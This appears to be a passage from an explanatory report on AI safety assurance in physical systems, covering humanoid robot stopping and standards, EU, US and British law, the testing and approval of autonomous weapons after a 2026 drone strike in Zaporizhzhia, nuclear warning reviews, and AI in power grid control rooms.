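A simulator has to approximate friction, contact and the way objects slip, and Chen and colleagues found that whether a simulated task counts as completed can depend on such details. Real cameras also get dirty, and grippers wear out. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real conditions the *reality gap*. The scenes were also tidier than a typical home. All three studies used robot arms that handled objects within reach, so they provide no evidence about robots that walk, or about how a robot responds when a toddler runs into the kitchen during a task.

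Homes are full of such surprises. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a warning from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit about children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them. His company has an interest in this claim, but the public evidence also suggests that robots are behind. Waymo can compare its crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles with that of human drivers, while robots have no comparable record. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. These reports can't establish whether the robots' decisions caused the increase, because automation often also changes the pace of the human work around it.

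### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

A fixed robot arm is usually safe once it loses power, but a humanoid falls over because its motors must keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown.

A rough calculation shows why. It treats a 1.7-metre, 70-kilogram humanoid as a stiff, uniform rod that pivots at the feet. If the power goes off while the robot is leaning by 5 degrees, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. Its head lands at a speed of √(3*gL*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *L* is the height, which is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The fall releases almost 600 joules, more than a hundred times the energy of the 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second. A real humanoid would fold at the knees and might land less hard, but people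 should still not stand next to it.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with the controller failed. Later they put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot, which can step in when the main software makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop.

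A controlled stop takes time and space. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its four-legged RBQ robot tells users to allow about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

The emergency stop on a fixed arm works even if every line of the arm's control software is wrong. A humanoid needs its motors, joint sensors and balancing software to get safely to the ground after something has already gone wrong. If the balancing software is what failed, the robot may have no good way to stop. That software therefore becomes part of the safety function, and an assessor would have to hold it to the same safety integrity level (SIL) as the stop itself.

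Agility's newest model, Digit 5, is designed to avoid needing an emergency stop. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, it uses cameras and AI software to detect people, and moves out of the way, stands still or sits down when someone approaches. Sitting is a sensible safe state because a robot close to the floor can lose power without falling far. But these responses protect a person only if the software detects that person first. A promotional video shows the robot responding this way, but not how often it fails to.

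Some makers have not got this far. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a trade show that humanoid makers "are silent with regards to safety" and that their robots lacked even a basic red stop button. Wise was promoting a company that sells safety as an advantage, but she was also criticizing her own industry.

### What the robot standards cover

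A study group on humanoids at IEEE, the engineering association, found that most robot standards were written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, and so don't fall over (IEEE, 2025).

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, including how makers and users should assess risks and reduce them, for example with stopping functions. ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as those that help people at home. Perlo and colleagues note that it emphasizes reliable sensors, handling uncertainty and checking decisions with more than one type of sensor. These measures should help a robot notice a person, but they would help less with the power bank on the stove, because every sensor would correctly detect both objects.

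Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits a humanoid robot in a warehouse well. In a proposal for a new standard, the British standards body BSI pointed out that the first doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around and the second doesn't cover industrial sites. It also noted that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance.

ISO is writing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, out for comment among the experts involved. DIN also lists it as a planned European standard. The website Humanoid Liability estimates final publication in 2027, but it is a weak source, and a committee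 draft normally goes through further rounds of voting before publication.

Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It would not cover the humanoids that Galbot runs in shops or any robot in a home. It also leaves out robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, and hazards from extreme climates or from loads such as molten metal and acid. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, is to follow. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to set requirements common to service and industrial robots, but it is only a working draft, an even earlier stage.

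A standard for legged robots came out in 2026. According to Li (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, an international committee led by Chinese experts set out how to measure the way these robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, and how well they perceive their surroundings and make decisions during a task. The standard measures performance, so a robot could score well without having a safe way to stop, and a buyer could wrongly take the standard as an assurance of safety.

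A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, covering safety, ethics, testing and components, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, while fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

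Humanoid robots may start working without fences before the safety rules for them are ready. Koetsier expects them to start within 18 months of October 2026 and judges that the rules are nowhere near ready.

Until the standards catch up, makers can limit their robots' use by contract. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) warns buyers not to use its four-legged robot in homes or near children, except as the documentation provides. Buyers of the AI inspection software agree that its output may be wrong and that someone should verify it independently. Buyers of the robot's arm in the EU or Britain agree to carry out their own conformity assessment for their intended use, because the arm legally counts as "partly completed machinery". This is reasonable, since only the buyer knows whether the arm will open doors or handle chemicals, but it leaves an important part of the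 safety argument to a customer who may never have written one.

### The law in the EU, the US and Britain

The EU has the most detailed law on robots. Its Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 to replace a 2006 directive, was written to apply from January 2027. It covers familiar hazards, such as unsuitable materials, missing emergency stops and people getting trapped, as well as machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying degrees of autonomy. Perlo and colleagues describe how independent evaluators, called notified bodies, test machines against these requirements.

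Three of the requirements matter especially for AI. A machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Its maker must ensure that data about safety-related decisions are kept for a year. And it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

Existing methods can handle the "movement space" part, because a geofence can enforce it. The "defined task" part is much harder to apply to a VLA model, whose main selling point is that the buyer can tell it to do almost anything. If the maker defines the task as "hand over objects on request", handing a knife to a baby falls within the task. If the maker instead lists every permitted object and recipient, the robot becomes much less useful.

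The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). So the machinery rules are due to apply at least ten months before any of these duties.

Perlo and colleagues, writing before the amendment, called the overlap between the two laws confusing. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep records for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires a year. They call this contradictory, which seems too strong, since a maker who keeps everything for a year complies with both. Their complaint about correcting the machine "at all times" is more serious, because the phrase has two readings that would lead to very different robots. It could mean that a person must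 be able to override the robot in the middle of a movement, or only that the maker must be able to send it a software update.

Perlo and colleagues found larger gaps in the US and Britain, where the most relevant rules cover cars and drones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated company legally responsible while a car drives itself. This was fairly easy to add because cars have a long history of regulation, which care robots lack. In the US, a proposed federal programme called AV STEP would have makers of driverless vehicles disclose how they develop and supervise them. Perlo and colleagues think it could be extended to other machines, but it isn't clear which agency would oversee humanoid robots.

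Perlo and colleagues identify three gaps in safety policy that all three places share. There is no suitable process for certifying robots that can go almost anywhere, and laboratories that test locks and materials are not equipped to judge a robot's decisions. No law requires robots to pass benchmarks, and few benchmarks existed in 2025. The rules for monitoring robots after sale are vague about who should do it. The researchers want governments to require safety evaluations and certification before robots are used in public.

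The 2026 experiments are a start on the missing benchmarks, but before a regulator could adopt them as a certification test, someone would have to decide what score is good enough. A model that completes 0.4% of hazardous instructions does about a hundred times better than one that completes 39.6%. Whether 0.4% is acceptable depends on how often people will give robots such instructions, which nobody has measured.

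## How are autonomous weapons tested and approved before use?

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that AI on board the drone had picked its final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

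Unlike a warehouse robot, which is safe if it hurts nobody, a weapon is meant to do harm, so its assurance has to show that it harms only what its users intend to attack and may lawfully attack.

### What is known about the Zaporizhzhia strike

The account comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside them. Nvidia makes these small computers for robotics and computer vision, and they cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own and denied selling them in Russia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents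 first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The data on the module were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say they found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The investigators inferred from this evidence that the operator chose a particular petrol station before launch. As the drone approached, its software was to find a suitable object there, reportedly a propane tank, and fly the drone into it. The drone instead hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

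If the drone had no antenna, nobody could have steered it at the end, but that wouldn't show that it selected its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The code is stronger evidence of target selection, though it shows what the software could do, not what it computed on that flight. The reporters photographed modules from the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. All the physical evidence comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, nonetheless calls the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

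Even if the whole account is right, the deaths happened because a person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city and the drone then failed to get around a building, not because of a recognition error. Better recognition would have led it to a propane tank, and hitting that might have killed more people. Testing can show whether a weapon does what its users want, but it offers little protection when the main danger is the target they choose.

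Until recently, the Russian and Ukrainian armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets themselves, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### Why weapons are harder to assure than cars

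Soldiers study enemy weapons and change their behaviour to make those weapons fail, whereas pedestrians don't study a taxi's software to find out what it fails to recognise. Autonomous weapons therefore face distribution shift caused by an opponent who looks for the most damaging shift available. Suppose a recogniser is tested on 3,000 different civilian vehicles and mistakes none of them for a tank. By the 3/*p* rule, this supports an error rate below one in a thousand, provided that conditions stay the same. If the enemy then starts moving rockets in ordinary lorries, the developers have to train the software to attack some lorries, and the old test results no longer apply.

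Representative data are also scarce. An army can photograph its own vehicles on its training grounds as often as it likes, but it will have far fewer pictures of the enemy's newest launcher, and fewer still of that launcher in snow, under netting or half destroyed. Developers can fill the gaps with simulated images, but these have to reproduce the features the network uses realistically.

Armies have a good reason to keep test results secret, since an enemy could exploit a weapon's weaknesses. But while independent researchers can check Waymo's crash data, secrecy prevents them from checking these results. There is no public record of how many autonomous attacks have taken place or how many went wrong, although a few failures are well known, such as the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. After a strike in enemy territory, it may be impossible to establish who died, let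 alone whether the software, the operator or faulty intelligence was responsible.

Wartime updates make the problem worse. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, engineers may want to send out a retrained model within days. That leaves little time for testing, but waiting leaves soldiers with a weapon that no longer works properly. The Pentagon recognises the danger of delay and requires developers to show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour.

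### When most of the detections are civilian

Target-recognition software can be accurate on both military and civilian vehicles, yet most of its target reports can still be wrong when civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. In an invented example, the software detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. If it searches an area with 10 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it will flag on average 9.5 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones, so about 80% of its reports will be wrong.

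On average, the software flags 9.5 of the military vehicles and 40 of the civilian ones, so about 81% of its detections (40 out of 49.5) are civilian. This share depends heavily on the mix of vehicles, even though the software is the same in every row of this table.

| Civilian vehicles for each military one | Share of detections that are civilian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 200 | 81% |

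A test on a range with equal numbers of military targets and civilians would make the weapon look almost perfect. The weapon's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in, has to include the number of civilians nearby, which can change within hours if people start to flee along a road in the area.

Where civilian vehicles outnumber targets 200 to one, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 1,900 if civilian vehicles are to make up no more than 10% of those it flags. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take a test on about 5,700 different civilian vehicles without a mistake, all typical of the place where the army will use the weapon. Such a test is feasible for one place and season, unlike the billions of miles of driving that some claims about self-driving cars require. But it would have to be repeated whenever the software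 or the enemy's methods changed much.

A second sensor could also help. If a heat camera had the same error rate as the first camera, but its errors were independent, and the weapon attacked only when both agreed, the civilian share would fall to about 8%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A fuel lorry with a long tank may resemble a missile launcher in both shape and heat, so both cameras could misidentify it, which would be a common-cause failure.

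Choosing targets that few civilian objects resemble may help more than improving the software that recognises them. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Civilian radars exist, but very few objects on a city street emit signals like those of an air-defence battery. "Any lorry carrying soldiers" is a much more dangerous target category because civilian lorries can look similar.

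These percentages describe detections, not deaths. A person who examines each detection can reject the false ones if there is time. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that there may not be enough time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When the weapon acts without human review, any false detection can lead to an attack.

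### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon in the United States?

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. They don't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". Pentagon policy didn't contain that phrase even before the revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The steps below come from the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

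If the US Army wants a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds, officials must first classify it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. The drone is therefore autonomous, because its operator has selected only a type of target, rocket launchers.

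The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks can be unclear. The Zaporizhzhia operator reportedly chose a petrol station and left the software to find a propane tank there. Under the American definitions, that could be a semi-autonomous attack if the propane tanks at one station count as a specific group that the operator selected. It would be autonomous if the software could attack anything in its trained categories. Just Security gives another example, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

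Officials next check whether the weapon is *exempt* from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify, even though the 2003 shootdowns involved that kind of weapon. The rocket-launcher drone is not exempt because it searches for targets to attack.

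It therefore needs two senior approvals, one before formal development begins and one before troops receive it. The main checks are as follows.

| | Before development | Before use by troops |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
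| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
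| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the reviewers must also verify that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask its operator for instructions. Its design and the plan for using it must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

An approved weapon needs both approvals again if *changes* to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are so large that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Adding fuel lorries to the drone's targets would presumably require new approvals, but retraining it on pictures of the same launchers in snow might not, even though the retraining could change every number in the network. The directive requires testing in either case, but somebody has to decide whether a change is large enough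 for a new review.

In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. Congress has since required notification of such waivers, according to the entry for *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Soon after the directive was revised, Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for restrictions on these weapons, called for limits on the waivers and for transparent reviews. It also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

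The process covers most of the right subjects, including a changing enemy and monitoring after release, but the directive sets no numerical limit on dangerous failures. A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a function may fail dangerously, whereas the directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare and limited. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Without a published threshold for at least each type of weapon, an outsider can't tell a demanding review from a lenient one. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, since a missile interceptor over the open sea endangers fewer civilians than a drone in a city.

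The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but no major new limits on development (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change, so a new edition could alter any of the steps above.

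### Legal reviews and Britain's approach

A weapons review is a legal check on whether an army could use a new weapon at all. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a member, and although the United States is not, the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules.

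Lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets and limit its effects. With a rifle, the lawyers can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier and examine the rifle itself. With the rocket-launcher drone, part of that choice is in the software, so they need error rates from the engineers. They also need to know where the army plans to use the drone, because the same recogniser could be acceptable in a desert battle and indiscriminate in a city, as the base-rate figures illustrate. A sensible review would therefore approve the drone only for stated conditions.

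Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, from office software to weapons, and to every stage from design to retirement. This scope is an advantage over the American directive, which covers only weapon systems, because a program that recommends targets can be as dangerous as one that steers a missile. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI.

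JSP 936 sets duties, but engineers have to make the safety argument themselves. To help them, the ministry's laboratory, Dstl, sponsored the 2021 *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. The templates outline arguments about hazards, safety requirements, machine-learned components, separate safety monitors and changes to a system over time. They also include outlines for defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might be wrong.

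For the rocket-launcher drone, one claim might be that it never attacks outside its ten-kilometre square. Engineers could support this with ordinary code that compares the drone's position with the boundary, and perhaps with a proof. An obvious defeater is that the enemy might falsify the satellite signal, so the drone would need another way to check its position. A second claim, that it attacks only rocket launchers, is much harder to support. The template can show where the evidence should go, but engineers would still have to find thousands of representative pictures from a war that hasn't started.

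### Fewer testers and tighter deadlines

A Pentagon office separate from the people who develop weapons checks whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The director also approves test plans and assesses results for major programmes, and can take on smaller ones. The armed services are responsible for most of the testing.

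In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, calling some of its functions redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Cheap autonomous drones are likely to be numerous and to change often, and a cut of this size makes such weapons harder to examine. Smaller offices don't always do worse work, though, and duplicated checks can waste time.

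According to the same article, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would give the test office more to do. The bill would put the directive's review process into law and have the office ensure that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and operators would need a way to stop the weapons. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the missing accident record, at least inside the government. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

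Military leaders are in a hurry. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Another memo is meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Speed is easier to justify for these weapons than for ones that search for targets on the ground, because waiting leaves people exposed to drone attacks and the drones being shot down usually carry nobody.

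The June presidential order does call for more testing capacity. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and it envisages a dedicated test range if Congress funds it.

### Precision, reliability and bans

One of the two main arguments for autonomous weapons is that they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that needs its pilot may crash anywhere once it loses contact, while one with its own guidance can continue to the target or turn back. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, according to Just Security. This is a strong argument for autonomous steering, but it doesn't show that the software should also choose whom or what to attack.

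The other argument is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and it can guide a small warhead to one part of a vehicle where a less accurate weapon would need a larger blast. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), El País' Spanish version of the New York Times article, reports that some experts consider such weapons safer. They may be right, as supporters of driverless cars seem to have been on the streets where Waymo operates, but nobody has published a comparable safety record for weapons. Precision also doesn't protect civilians when the software misidentifies its target, for example by mistaking a civilian lorry for a launcher.

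A second camp thinks autonomous weapons may eventually have a place but can't yet be shown to be reliable. The AI company Anthropic took this position in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

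The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon, and that troops can't depend on a product whose maker might withdraw it. A contractor's veto could be dangerous during a battle. But a weapon can be lawful without being reliable enough, and a company that knows how its model fails has information its customer needs.

The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology company, and the dispute went to court. The June order then made the government's position general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's principles, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses this rule, which many observers consider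 a response to the Anthropic case.

The order also requires safeguards against any company disabling an AI system that troops rely on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes should help with assurance because it targets the kind of unannounced update that worried Lee and colleagues. Preventing the supplier from switching off the model is more questionable, because the supplier may be the first to discover a serious fault.

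The third position is that some uses should be illegal however well the weapons perform. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that act without human involvement, according to El País. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. One reason is that better test results wouldn't settle who is accountable. In the case of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully.

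Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, regard the military use of AI as inevitable and propose constraints including meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a weapon's life. These would satisfy people who mainly object to unreliability, but not those who think software should never choose a human target.

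The United Nations wanted a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments agreed in 2016 to set up an expert group, but its talks have not produced a treaty, partly because governments disagree about which weapons count as fully autonomous. Compliance would be hard to verify. Some drones can already complete an attack alone and need an operator's permission only as a matter of policy. An inspector examining the hardware might not be able to distinguish them from drones that attack without permission.

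### Reviews of nuclear systems

Nobody can test an AI nuclear warning system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none since such systems were built. Every alarm so far has been false. Because attacks are so rare, even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. A single false alarm could be catastrophic if leaders believed it.

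The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Banning AI from making launch decisions would not address many of the concerns of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on an AI assessment that an attack is under way, with only minutes to question it.

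Williams wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out *fail-safe reviews* that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central and that adequate testing is possible. Williams warns that AI may invalidate all three.

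Such a review could start by tracing where AI contributes to a warning. If two supposedly separate warnings depend on the same model, for example, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack than it appears. Reviewers could find this risk of common-cause failure without knowing the model's error rate. They would need access to some of a government's most secret systems, which is one reason outsiders can't do the review.

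## What rules and checks apply to AI in power grid operation?

Power grids are subject to published safety rules that a regulator can enforce, so outsiders can examine more than they can with weapons. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can fine companies that break them. NERC wrote most of these standards for equipment with fixed settings and for software that changes only when somebody installs a new version.

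### How a grid protects itself without AI

The fastest defence is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they indicate a fault. One common type divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance. Suppose a 100-kilometre, 345-kilovolt line has an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, or 30 ohms in total. When the line carries 500 megawatts, the relay measures more than 200 ohms. If a tree causes a short circuit halfway along, the relay measures about 15 ohms. Engineers might set it to trip immediately below 24 ohms, which covers the nearest 80% of the line, and after a short delay for faults farther away. The relay can still be wrong, because a very heavy load at low voltage can look like a distant fault.

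Frequency control keeps generation equal to demand. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is *f* × Δ*P* / (2*HS*), where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power, and *S* is the total rating of the generators still running. *H* is how many seconds their stored rotational energy could supply that rating. If a 60-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatts of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds loses 1,000 megawatts, the frequency begins to fall by 0.15 hertz per second. At that rate, it would reach 59.5 hertz, roughly where North American grids start cutting off customers automatically, in a little over three seconds.

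No operator could respond in time to a drop in grid frequency. Instead, governors on the generators open valves within seconds, and a central program then adjusts selected plants every few seconds to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. People handle the slower decisions, such as which plants to start for the evening.

### One line out

Grid operators also prepare for equipment failures. Under the *N-1 rule*, a grid with *N* elements in service must survive the loss of any one of them, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloads that spread.

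Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts and two identical lines connect it to cheap power stations far away. Each line can carry 600 megawatts.

| Power imported | On each line | On the remaining line if one fails | Meets N-1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 500 MW (83% of its limit) | 1,000 MW (167%) | No |
| 600 MW | 300 MW (50%) | 600 MW (100%) | Yes |

In the first row, nothing is overloaded and no alarm is sounding, but a single fault could cause a blackout in the city. The operators therefore import only 600 megawatts and pay local plants to generate the other 400. If each line could carry 700 megawatts for 15 minutes, and local plants could add 100 megawatts within that time, the operators could import 700.

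Real grids have many parallel paths, so when a line fails, its power spreads over several others. The new flow on each of those lines is its old flow plus *d* times the flow the failed line was carrying, where *d* is the share of the failed line's flow that shifts onto that line. For example, a line with a limit of 800 megawatts might be carrying 700 when a neighbour carrying 500 fails. If 30% of the neighbour's power shifts onto it, the line will carry 700 + 0.3 × 500 = 850 megawatts and be overloaded. Software repeats such calculations for a long list of possible failures. NERC's standards require operators to assess their grid in this way at least every 30 minutes.

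The requirement that no line exceed its limit after any single failure is exact, and a computer can check it in seconds. Engineers of driverless cars have no such requirement for recognizing pedestrians, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. If an AI program recommended importing the full 1,000 megawatts because it was cheaper, an ordinary N-1 calculation would expose the mistake.

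But the calculation needs a correct state estimate, which the Midwest lacked for hours in 2003. It also needs correct models of how power plants respond to a disturbance, and a list of possible failures that includes the important ones. The usual list covers failures of lines and generators but not failures caused by software updates.

### What AI does on grids now

Forecasting is the most established use. Operators use forecasts to decide how much generation to have ready, though a forecast doesn't operate any equipment. ERCOT, for example, forecasts the charge in Texas's batteries. If operators believe the batteries hold 5,000 megawatt-hours, they can plan on 2,500 megawatts for two hours. If the batteries hold only 3,000 megawatt-hours, they run out after 72 minutes, perhaps just as demand peaks.

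Grid operators also use AI to detect anomalies. ERCOT uses an automated tool to look for unusual price spikes in its market. In California, besides the nightly outage review, an AI agent continuously monitors critical outages and alerts staff to new reliability concerns, according to Khuhro.

Grid operators face too much data and a growing mental load, so a working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied AI in network operation from 2022 to 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute has since released aLLarMa, which answers questions about alarms in plain English and picks out the critical ones, according to a presentation by EPRI (2026). Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory. It runs on the operator's own computers and has Energy Department funding.

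NERC's standards now require control rooms to have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. Such a monitor would detect that a language model had crashed, but not that a model running normally had put the most important alarm at the bottom of the list.

Software comes closest to acting alone when it controls batteries and small generators. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices, offers a battery's power to the market and controls when the battery charges, using machine learning for part of this. The owner sets limits in advance, but nobody approves each command. Conventional electronics still keep the battery within its voltage and temperature limits, so a bad decision about one battery usually costs money rather than causing a hazard, though a bad decision sent to a hundred thousand batteries at once is more serious.

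### Switching lines in a simulator

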